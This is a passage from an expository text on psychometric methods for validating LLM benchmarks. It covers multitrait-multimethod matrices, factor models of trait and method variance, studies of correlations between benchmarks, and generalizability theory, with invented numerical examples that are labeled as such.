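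Most of the real matrices Campbell and Fiske collected were worse than this example. In a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In rats, activity-wheel measures of hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each measure did with itself on retesting. One of the better results came from trainee clinical psychologists, whose assertiveness was rated by staff, teammates and themselves. Those ratings correlated at between 0.46 and 0.71 and passed both comparisons, while the invented example passes only one.

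When two methods do not agree at all, Campbell and Fiske advised considering three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's criteria to 56 AI benchmarks.

### Dividing a score into trait, method and error

Campbell and Fiske inspected their matrices by eye and considered summary statistics premature. Later researchers turned to factor analysis, which explains the correlations among observed scores by a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. The general model, as Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, presents it, writes each score as a sum. For one benchmark run in one way, this is

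*y* = τ + λ<sub>T</sub>*T* + λ<sub>M</sub>*M* + *e*.

Here *y* is a model's score, τ is a constant for that test, *T* is the model's level on the construct, *M* is its level on the method factor, and *e* is error. The loadings, λ<sub>T</sub> and λ<sub>M</sub>, measure how strongly the score depends on each factor. Maul points out that "method factor" is a misleading name, because *M* varies between the people who take the test, not between methods. In the example, *M* for multiple choice would be something like a model's skill at using lettered options. If the format lowers every model's score by the same five points, that loss is included in τ.

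The model treats *T*, *M* and *e* as uncorrelated. For scores with a variance of 1, the shares of variance therefore add up:

λ<sub>T</sub>² + λ<sub>M</sub>² + error variance = 1.

The invented matrix is enough to estimate these shares if we make the simplifying assumptions that all four scores have the same loadings and that the two method factors are uncorrelated. We write φ for the correlation between the two constructs.

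- Scores that share only the construct correlate at λ<sub>T</sub>², which averages 0.575.
- Scores that share neither correlate at φλ<sub>T</sub>², which averages 0.375, so φ is about 0.65.
- Scores that share only the method correlate at φλ<sub>T</sub>² + λ<sub>M</sub>², which averages 0.725, so λ<sub>M</sub>² is 0.35.

About 57.5% of the variance then comes from the construct, 35% from the method and 7.5% from error. This split assumes that the methods are uncorrelated. If the two method factors correlate at 0.30, the same averages imply 42.5% for the construct and 50% for the method, and the observed correlations cannot determine which split is right.

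Campbell and Fiske ran into this ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon's analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, a little over 21% to the form of the questions and a little over 11% to their subject. The general factor might have been technical competence, perhaps from workshop experience. It might also have been test-taking skill, because both types of question were multiple choice and used the same machine-readable answer sheets. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret the general factor without adding more dissimilar methods and traits. They regarded the 21% as a minimum for the effect of test form, since it covered only what the two forms did not share.

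An evaluator who drops the simplifying assumptions needs to measure more constructs with more methods. The two-by-two example has six correlations, but the general model has ten unknowns: eight loadings, the correlation between the constructs and the correlation between the methods. With three constructs and three methods, there are 36 correlations for 24 unknowns. *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (Marsh and Bailey, 1991) gives this as the minimum design.

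Even a large enough matrix often produces no usable answer. Marsh and Bailey fitted the general model to 255 matrices built from surveys of 1,556 American schoolboys, with the four survey rounds as the methods, and to 180 matrices of simulated data. The model gave a proper solution for 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. Otherwise, the calculation may never settle on an answer or may produce an impossible result, such as a negative variance. Proper solutions were least common for small matrices with few test-takers.

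Marsh and Bailey had much more success with a model that has no method factors and instead lets the errors of scores from the same method correlate. It gave proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones, but it assumes that the effects of different methods are unrelated. In the invented example, this assumption leads to the 57.5% figure for the construct even if the methods overlap.

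A proper solution can also be misleading. Marsh (1989) found in three studies that factors labelled "method" sometimes contained trait variance. This happens partly because the model defines a method factor as whatever the scores from one method still have in common after the trait factors have explained what they can.

These difficulties persist. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call the general model a conceptual "gold standard" but not an empirical one, and report that experts still disagree about which alternative to use. They return to Campbell and Fiske's direct comparisons and improve them by estimating each trait-method combination from several questions, so they can correct the correlations for measurement error, and by testing statistically whether one group of correlations is higher than another. They demonstrate the approach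 with data from 18,047 students.

Studies of LLMs have far fewer test-takers. Marsh and Bailey cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 and preferably 200, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) computed its matrix from 25. With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.80, wide enough to include every other correlation between different tests in the invented matrix. Related models, such as several versions from one developer, provide even less information. With a sample this small, comparing groups of correlations, taking their uncertainty into account, is more realistic than fitting the general model.

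Some evaluators also use factor models that have no term for method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) introduces convergent and discriminant evidence through the basic model *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *f* stands for the capabilities and *L* for the loadings. If several benchmarks share an answer format, the effect of that format can end up in the estimate of a capability, because the equation has no separate term for it.

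### Interchangeable and structurally different methods

Researchers had often chosen among these models by trying several and keeping one that fitted the data. Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, argued that the choice should depend on the kind of method. Methods are interchangeable when they are drawn at random from a set of equivalent ones. They are structurally different when each is fixed and provides a distinct perspective, so that replacing one with another could lose information. Eid, Geiser and Koch (2025), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data*, give the example of students rating a professor's teaching. The students in the class are interchangeable raters, but the professor's self-rating could not replace a student's rating.

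The distinction can be applied to LLM benchmarks as follows.

| Implementation choice | Kind of method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of a prompt, drawn from a defined pool | Interchangeable | No wording has special status, and the evaluator could have drawn others |
| Random orders of the answer options | Interchangeable | Each order presents the same task |
| Multiple choice or free response | Structurally different | One allows a model to recognise or eliminate answers; the other requires it to produce one |
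| Exact matching or an LLM judge | Structurally different | They accept different evidence of a correct answer |
| Prompts in English or Bengali | Structurally different | They require different language skills |
| Several LLM judges | Depends on the claim | They are interchangeable only if the evaluator samples from a defined pool of judges and the claim covers that pool |

According to *Measuring Method Effects*, an overview of this research, the two kinds of method need different definitions of a method effect. For interchangeable methods, the effect is a deviation from a common trait. If a model averages 70% over a large pool of paraphrases and gets 66% with one of them, the effect of that wording on that model is −4 points, apart from random error. Generalizability theory also treats interchangeable conditions as a sample.

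When the methods are structurally different, the evaluator chooses one as a reference and compares the others with it. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) describes a factor model for this case, with a method factor for every method except the reference. If free response is the reference, the method factor for multiple choice is the part of an LLM's multiple-choice performance that its free-response performance does not predict. The trait factor then represents mathematical reasoning as free response measures it.

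This choice of definition can greatly change the size of the method effect, even with the same data. Under the common-trait calculation above, the method accounts for 0.35 of the 0.925 of reliable (non-error) variance, or 38%. With free response as the reference, the average correlation between the two methods, corrected for unreliability, is 0.575/0.925, or about 0.62. Its square is 0.39, so 61% of the reliable variance in multiple-choice scores is specific to multiple choice.

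Using the wrong model can also change what the trait factor means. In the 2015 article's simulations of structurally different methods, fitting a separate method factor with free loadings for each method made method factors unstable more often, and the usual fit measures often failed to reveal the mistake. If a method factor disappears, the trait factor represents that method's version of the construct. An evaluator could then report a "mathematical reasoning" factor that actually represents multiple-choice mathematical reasoning.

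Evaluators can partly check whether methods are interchangeable, because the model for interchangeable methods requires them all to have the same average difficulty and the same relation to the construct. A paraphrase that consistently lowers scores, or separates strong models from weak ones less well than the others do, is not interchangeable with them. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes applying the matrix to LLMs, groups direct, paraphrased and cross-lingual prompts together as methods. Under the distinction above, disagreement between a direct prompt and a paraphrase is a problem for any claim about the task in general, whereas disagreement between English and Bengali prompts may reflect a real difference in what the model can do.

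### What counts as a different method

Campbell and Fiske advised researchers to choose methods they had no prior reason to think shared variance, or at least to vary the data source, setting and scoring. They gave no objective test of whether two methods differ enough. They accepted that independence is a matter of degree, so a researcher can get better convergent evidence by choosing more similar methods. In one personality study they reanalysed, people's self-ratings correlated at an average of about 0.52 with their scores on a self-report questionnaire. Peer ratings correlated at only 0.39 with the self-ratings and 0.33 with the questionnaire.

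*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) assessed convergent evidence by correlating language models' scores on two questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. Both rely on a model's answers to questionnaire items, so agreement between them is closer to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum than agreement between a questionnaire and the model's behaviour in conversation would be. Agreement between two multiple-choice templates would be equally weak evidence for a benchmark's validity.

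The same variable can be treated as a trait in one analysis and a method in another. Campbell and Fiske first arranged part of the social-intelligence data with social intelligence and mental alertness as the traits, and memory, comprehension and vocabulary tests as the methods. The three measures of social intelligence correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31, which gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait. They then rearranged the same data, with memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity in this arrangement, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47.

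Maul gives a modern example from schools. If students rank differently on multiple-choice science questions and on practical experiments, the difference could come from skills specific to each format, or the two formats could measure different and equally important kinds of scientific ability. Both could be true at once. Method effects are usually defined as variance beyond what the construct explains, which Maul considers loose. This definition leaves out a bias that shifts everyone's score equally, and it seems to include random error.

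Campbell and Fiske held that the distinction between trait and method depends on what the test is meant to measure, and Messick later took a similar view of irrelevant variance. For example, a tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance unless the questionnaire is meant to measure that tendency. Maul goes further and asks researchers to specify in advance what the attribute is, what it is not, and how it affects the score.

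Marsh, Guo and colleagues drop the assumption that the second dimension is noise. They apply the same analysis to both dimensions and decide whether either is a nuisance based on the research question. Their demonstration crosses five constructs, such as interest and achievement, with five school subjects, where differences between subjects matter in their own right. This approach suits languages or professional fields in an LLM benchmark. It is less helpful for an extraction script that rejects correct answers, because no one would want to treat that as an ability.

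None of these replies provides a general rule, but together they make it harder to choose the labels after seeing the results. Evaluators also have an advantage over psychologists because they can read the prompts and code and list exactly what two implementations share. Fiske (1997), in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, thought that psychology lacked a theory of its methods. Physicists have many ways of measuring temperature and a theory that explains why each one works, so they can tell which instrument is at fault when readings differ. Fiske suggested that, until psychologists had a similar theory, they should label each set of measurements by its method as well as its construct. In the invented example, evaluators would publish "mathematical reasoning, multiple choice" and "mathematical reasoning, free response" as separate results.

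## What correlations between LLM benchmarks show

Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires measuring every construct by every method, but most existing benchmarks measure one construct in one format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues therefore used a looser design. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models more similarly than benchmarks that claim to measure different things.

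### Sorting 56 benchmarks by concept

The models came from 31 families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The open models had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization). The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal (declining harmful requests).

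The researchers assigned concepts to benchmarks based on the phrase each benchmark's makers used for what it measures. They used the categories of HELM, Stanford's benchmark collection, where these existed, and otherwise grouped similar phrases. One benchmark's "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's "content safety" both became "safety detection". These labels are broad, so if two benchmarks with the same label disagree, one may be faulty, or their makers may have meant different things.

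The models saw no worked examples and ran at temperature 1. Prompts for short answers usually included a format instruction, such as responding only with a letter, and the harness cut off multiple-choice answers after five tokens.

Two checks then removed eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range, too little to rank models reliably. The other four required short free-text answers, and the researchers' ranking of three models differed from HELM's. The models' outputs showed that format caused the difference. On one of these benchmarks, bAbI, the prompt required a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items asked for a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the prompt could not get these items right, and 47 models scored zero on all of them. The two checks left 48 benchmarks, of which 37 also had right-or-wrong scores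 for each item.

### Agreement within and between concepts

For every pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. They added a test based on individual items, using a standard formula for the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

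Here θ is the model's level on some trait and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers fitted this formula to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and checked how well each version predicted them. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

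The table shows how much the AUC improved when each benchmark had its own trait. A value near zero means that one trait predicts the answers about as well as two. All the values are small, probably because both versions include item difficulty, which already predicts many answers. Comparing rows is therefore more informative than looking at the size of any one value.

| Pair of benchmarks | Mean improvement in AUC |
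|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Same capability concept, all such pairs | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept, all such pairs | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Correlations between safety benchmarks were weak. The average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a developer who replaced one bias benchmark with another could get an almost unrelated ranking of models.

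A safety concept may have several dimensions, because what counts as safe depends on the task, the user and the norms that apply. Desai and colleagues therefore do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate with each other. If bias is a composite of this kind, low correlations between its parts are not a flaw, but a developer who reports only one bias benchmark has left out most of the construct.

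The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because they correlated with each other whether or not they were meant to measure the same concept. With summarization excluded, the average correlation between benchmarks for the same capability concept was no higher than between benchmarks for different ones. In the item test, two reasoning benchmarks were slightly less alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. This is convergent evidence without discriminant evidence, as in the old tests of social intelligence, and it gives little support for treating "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores as measures of two separate abilities.

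Refusal and over-refusal did separate. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two concepts are distinct, but a single tendency to refuse could also produce the negative correlation, since a model that refuses everything would do perfectly on refusal and fail over-refusal. The item test can't show which explanation is right, because a formula with one trait cannot represent an inverse relationship unless someone first reverses one set of scores.

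### Shared format or shared concept

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a coherent construct, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with correlations within a benchmark higher by 0.72 on average. How a benchmark poses and scores its questions seems to affect these scores more than which group the questions are about.

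The researchers then looked at reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of these concepts has benchmarks in more than one score format. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format.

| How the researchers coded format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
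| Multiple choice, exact matching of free text, or LLM judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three format categories, a shared format predicts similarity about twice as strongly as a shared concept. With only two categories, the effect of a shared concept disappears. Desai and colleagues conclude that a shared LLM judge predicts similarity more strongly than a shared concept does.

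That conclusion is less secure than the coefficients suggest. In this subset, every benchmark with an LLM judge measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark has no judge. Sorting the benchmarks by judge is therefore almost the same as separating refusal from reasoning and comprehension. Since reasoning and comprehension benchmarks rank models in similar ways, this split would fit the correlations well even if judges had no effect. The researchers also replaced the default judge on four benchmarks with another model, and the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. A quirk of one judge is therefore an unlikely explanation, but because both judges graded refusal, this check can't separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of measuring refusal.

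The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench is the only refusal benchmark scored without a judge, and its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the judged refusal tests. It correlates at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. This looks like a method effect, although choosing between two lettered options may also be a different skill from declining a request. The item test makes this less clear, because the answers on SG-Bench and on these reasoning benchmarks fit separate traits noticeably better than a single trait. A better design would score several refusal datasets and several reasoning datasets both by multiple choice and with a judge.

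The study of 25 models mentioned earlier applied the matrix more directly. It compared models' questionnaire answers about themselves with their behavior and found a gap. This is a more demanding check of convergent evidence than comparing two questionnaires, but the gap alone doesn't show which measure is flawed, and the sample is small.

### Benchmarks that follow another construct

Correlations can also show that a single benchmark is mislabeled. One example is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because it is biased, or merely because it reasons badly.

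Desai and colleagues calculated BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy follows reasoning more closely than bias. The same calculation for OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, supported its existing label over every capability concept they tried, so the method doesn't relabel every benchmark as a capability test.

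Part of the BBQ result could still be a method effect, because BBQ and the reasoning benchmarks both report the percentage of correct answers, while several of the other bias benchmarks report a difference between demographic groups. Either way, BBQ accuracy is weak evidence about bias on its own. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

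Scoring refusals as wrong answers can also blur what a benchmark measures. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of its 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong on benchmarks with an answer key. The model's low score could mean that it lacks the knowledge or that it declined to share it. These are different safety properties, because someone might get around a refusal.

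The main patterns hold for both older and newer models. Desai and colleagues checked nine of their results separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and eight held in both groups. The exception was the OR-Bench check, where the estimate was in the same direction but too uncertain in the smaller samples.

### A general factor in 4,000 models

If one general ability drives scores on many benchmarks, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will correlate even if each also measures something of its own. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove such a factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) modelled it directly, using fewer benchmarks and far more models. It used 4,287 submissions to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models until March 2025. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro for knowledge, GPQA for graduate-level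 science, BBH and MuSR for reasoning, hard problems from MATH for mathematics, and IFEval for following instructions.

The researchers repeatedly drew a small random sample of items from each benchmark and fitted six factor structures to it. In the table, "misfit" is RMSEA, a standard index of how far a structure's implied correlations differ from the observed ones, so lower is better. The last column gives the AUC for answers not used in the fitting, so higher is better.

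| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | All benchmarks measure the same ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability influences six benchmark abilities, which influence the answers | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | The six benchmark abilities are distinct but related | 0.05 | 0.73 |
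| Bifactor | A general factor and a separate benchmark factor both influence each answer | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure because it does well at both fitting the observed correlations and predicting new answers. The correlated version fits the correlations slightly better but predicts new answers much worse, a sign that it has fitted noise. Independent factors predict answers well but wrongly imply that scores on different benchmarks are unrelated.

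The bifactor equation has the same form as the trait-method equation for the matrix:

*y* = λ<sub>g</sub>*g* + λ<sub>k</sub>*f*<sub>k</sub> + *e*,

where *g* is the general factor and *f*<sub>k</sub> is whatever else the items of benchmark *k* have in common. That could be an ability that only this benchmark tests, or it could be the benchmark's format. The equation cannot tell them apart, because each benchmark has only one format.

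Only two of the six benchmark factors were fairly reliable, IFEval's at 0.68 and the mathematics problems' at 0.62. The other four had reliabilities below 0.30. These estimates came from small samples of items, so the factors should be more reliable for the full benchmarks. The researchers also shuffled the items between benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. The bifactor structure's misfit rose only from 0.049 to 0.058, so much of its good fit comes from its flexibility rather than from how the items are grouped. Hardy and colleagues also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether this happens with LLMs.

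### Where the differences between leaderboard scores come from

In a second analysis, Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in the leaderboard's scores among the benchmark, the contributor (roughly, the account that submitted the model), the model's architecture, and its deployment type, which includes how its developers had tuned it. They also estimated the interactions between these four sources.

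| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Deployment type | 2% |
| Interactions that involve the benchmark | 15% |
| Other interactions | 12% |
| Remainder | 15% |

The benchmark's 43% share of the variance mostly reflects difficulty. On average, the models got 49% of BBH items and 12% of the mathematics problems right. Difficulty that all models share does not change their ranking, but interactions that involve the benchmark can. These interactions account for about a quarter of the variance that remains after the benchmark's 43% is removed, while the contributor accounts for 15% and the architecture for 7%.

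The contributor's share reflects differences in how people build models, including their training data, tuning methods and computing budgets. The leaderboard does not record most of these differences. Hardy and colleagues caution against treating the share as a causal effect of the contributor.

Hugging Face scored every submission with one harness, a public version of EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, so none of the shares in the table measures the effect of who ran the test or how they implemented it. If another harness would have favoured different models, that effect is mixed into the differences between models. In generalizability theory, a fixed condition like this is called a hidden facet.

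Submissions did differ in one implementation choice, which was whether they used a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. The researchers included this choice in the deployment type, together with tuning and numerical precision. In a later regression, models with a chat template did much better on the IFEval factor and worse on the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may harm more flexible reasoning. But the template also changes the text of the prompt, so the data can't separate the effects of training and presentation.

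The researchers also ranked the models by the general factor instead of by their average score. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the 40 or so models in the top 1% remained there, compared with 64% of the models in the bottom 1%.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are highly sensitive to noise. The positions also changed because the new ranking measures a general factor instead of the leaderboard's average score. A model that led the leaderboard because it was unusually good at following instructions would lose that advantage in the new ranking, even if the skill was real. The estimates of the general factor also account for a model's size, tuning and contributor, which the average does not. First place therefore depends heavily on what the ranking is for, and losing it doesn't show that a leaderboard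 winner was a bad model.

### What the general factor could be

A general factor means only that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The cause could be one broad ability, a method that the benchmarks share, or training that improves several separate abilities at once.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the strong general factors found in earlier studies are largely stand-ins for the number of parameters. One of those studies, by Ilić and Gignac, tried to sort leaderboard tasks into the abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but the data did not fit. They instead found a factor that influenced every benchmark and accounted for about 66% of the variance. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the factor models that psychologists developed do not account for it.

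A small calculation shows how size could create a general factor. Suppose that scores for mathematics and for history each correlate at 0.70 with model size, and that they correlate at 0.49 with each other. (These figures are invented.) The correlation that remains among models of equal size is

(0.49 − 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.

Model size then explains the whole correlation, just as age explains why shoe size correlates with reading skill in children. If the two scores correlated at 0.75 instead, the correlation after controlling for model size would be about 0.51, and something else would have to explain it.

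Kearns's structured capabilities model builds this idea into a factor model. Size influences several capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores:

capabilities = *w* log(size) + remainder

scores = *L* × capabilities + error

Here *w* contains the effect of size on each capability, and *L* contains the loadings. Because scores level off near 0% and 100%, Kearns first transforms them. Apart from scaling constants, a score *B* becomes log[(*B* − *c*)/(1 − *B*)], where *c* is the score expected from guessing. For questions with five answer options, *c* is 0.2, so a score of 0.6, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes log(0.4/0.4), which is zero.

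Kearns fitted the model to 4,395 submissions to the same leaderboard, using 19 BBH tasks. The model described the data better than an ordinary factor model, even after allowing for its complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better than a rival method that extracts capabilities without allowing for task-specific errors.

Size is probably only part of the explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's study, it accounted for 25% of the variance in the general factor. Models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data, and more or better data could also raise many abilities together. Many leaderboard submissions are also modified versions of a few base models, so they inherit their base model's strengths and weaknesses.

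Hardy and colleagues also found a strong link with size, but they treat the general factor as a capability that grows with scale, whereas Kearns treats the dominant factor as an illusion that scale creates. Correlations alone cannot show which view is right, because a single ability that grows with size and several abilities that grow together would produce similar scores. The case for a common ability would be stronger if training a model further on mathematics alone also raised its scores in unrelated subjects.

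A shared method is harder to rule out with these data. All 19 of Kearns's tasks used the letter format. The error term can absorb a formatting problem that affects one task, but not a general skill at using lettered options. The tasks Kearns held out for testing used the same format, so good predictions for them don't rule out an effect of that skill.

Desai and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the explanation. Their capability benchmarks included both free-text and multiple-choice questions, and the two formats did not form clearly separate groups, so something broader than skill with lettered options must link the benchmarks. That link could still involve method, since most of these benchmarks required a short answer in a fixed form. The five-token limit also left little room for written reasoning on multiple-choice questions, which may have made reasoning tests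 behave more like knowledge tests.

The choice of models also affects the correlations. A sample that runs from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters contains some models that are worse than others at nearly everything, which raises every correlation. Differences between reasoning and knowledge could be much easier to see among a few leading models of similar overall strength. Buyers usually choose among models like these, so a strong general factor across the whole market doesn't mean that one overall score is enough for them.

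## How generalizability theory divides the variance in scores

The leaderboard data in the last section came from a single harness, so we can't tell from it how much the differences between models depended on the harness. Generalizability theory is a set of methods for studies that vary the conditions of measurement. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each condition, and then to predict how reliable the scores would be under a different design. Psychologists developed it to fix a weakness in an older theory of test scores.

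### From one error to several

Classical test theory writes every observed score as

*X* = *T* + *E*,

where *T* is the test-taker's true score and *E* is random error. Reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*. The theory has only one error term, and what goes into it depends on how a researcher estimates reliability. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, from the American professional body for educational measurement, compares three common ways:

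| Method | What counts as error |
|---|---|
| Give the same items again on another occasion | The occasion |
| Give different items on another occasion | The occasion and the choice of items |
| Compare the items within one sitting | The choice of items |

Using different items on another occasion almost always gives the lowest reliability estimate, and comparing items within one sitting gives the highest. Researchers could report any of the three estimates as the test's reliability.

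Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out the alternative in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes their starting point, that an observed score is one of many that would have served the same purpose. People who use a score seldom care about the particular questions, examiner or moment of testing. Cronbach and colleagues therefore replaced the true score with the universe score, the average over all acceptable conditions. Kane's generalization step relies on the same average. A person can have several universe scores, because different users may accept different conditions.

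The theory also splits the error into parts, using analysis of variance, a technique that divides the total variation in a set of numbers among its sources. Researchers mostly use this technique to test whether an effect exists. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, points out that generalizability theory uses it without such tests, to estimate how much variance each source contributes.

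Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers questioned each of 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84. The interaction between survivors and interviewers contributed almost as much variance, 1.82, while the interaction between survivors and raters contributed only 0.27. With one interviewer and one rater, the reliability was 0.33. These figures imply that adding a second rater would raise it to 0.40, and adding a second interviewer instead would raise it to 0.48. The researchers could not have compared these options if interviewer and rater variance had been combined in a single error term.

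### Facets, universes and designs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare language models on mathematical reasoning. The models are the objects of measurement, which the scores are meant to tell apart. A facet is a set of similar conditions under which the evaluator could measure the models. This example has two facets, items and implementations. The evaluator could also split implementations into separate facets, such as prompts and graders, but would then have more variances to estimate.

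The universe of admissible observations contains every combination of item and implementation that the evaluator would accept. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan stresses that the investigator defines this universe. One researcher might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater of essays, while another might want high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but the first researcher's results may be of little use to the second.

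A generalizability study, or G study, collects scores from this universe and estimates the variance due to each source. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict the reliability of a particular testing procedure. The evaluator has to name a universe of generalization for the D study, which is the set of conditions that the final claim will cover. It can be narrower than the universe of admissible observations, as when an evaluator studies many implementations but makes a claim about just one.

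In a crossed design, every model answers every item under every implementation. In a nested design, each condition of one facet appears with only one condition of another, or with only one object. For example, items are nested within prompts if each prompt has its own items, and implementations are nested within models if each developer tests its own model in its own harness. Brennan's module recommends a crossed G study because the results of such a study can also predict the reliability of nested designs. A nested G study leaves some sources of variance mixed together, so it cannot predict the reliability of a crossed design.

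The evaluator also decides whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand in for others that the evaluator would have accepted, and fixed if the claim covers only the conditions in the study. At least one facet must be random, because if every repetition used the same items and the same implementation, there would be nothing to generalize to and the error would be zero by definition.

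Test items are rarely a literal random sample. Shavelson and Webb cite Jane Loevinger's 1965 objection that experts select items, and that random sampling requires some way of listing the population's members. They answer with Bruno de Finetti's concept of exchangeability, under which an evaluator may treat a facet as random if conditions outside the study could have replaced those in it. Interchangeable methods, such as paraphrases of a prompt, could qualify. Answer formats differ structurally, so the evaluator would treat them as fixed and either average the scores across formats or report them separately.

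### Seven sources of variance

Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended the theory to two facets in 1965. For model *m*, item *i* and implementation *h* (the letter *m* stands for the model in the next paragraphs, too), the score is

*X*<sub>mih</sub> = μ + ν<sub>m</sub> + ν<sub>i</sub> + ν<sub>h</sub> + ν<sub>mi</sub> + ν<sub>mh</sub> + ν<sub>ih</sub> + ν<sub>mih,e</sub>.

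*X* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ is the overall average. Each ν is an effect, a departure from what the simpler terms predict. Suppose the overall average is 67%, one model averages 75% across all items and implementations, and one implementation averages 63% across all models and items. The model's effect is +8 points and the implementation's is −4, so together they predict 71%. If the model averages 64% under that implementation, their interaction is −7 points.

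The variance of each effect is called a variance component. The effects are uncorrelated, so the seven components add up to the total variance of single scores. The invented values below add up to 0.220.

| Component | Value | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| σ²<sub>m</sub> | 0.020 | Some models are better than others overall |
| σ²<sub>i</sub> | 0.060 | Some items are harder than others for all models |
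| σ²<sub>h</sub> | 0.004 | Some implementations give lower scores to all models |
| σ²<sub>mi</sub> | 0.030 | Models find different items hard |
| σ²<sub>mh</sub> | 0.006 | Implementations favour different models |
| σ²<sub>ih</sub> | 0.010 | Some items are harder under one implementation than another |
| σ²<sub>mih,e</sub> | 0.090 | The three-way interaction, random variation between runs, and anything else |

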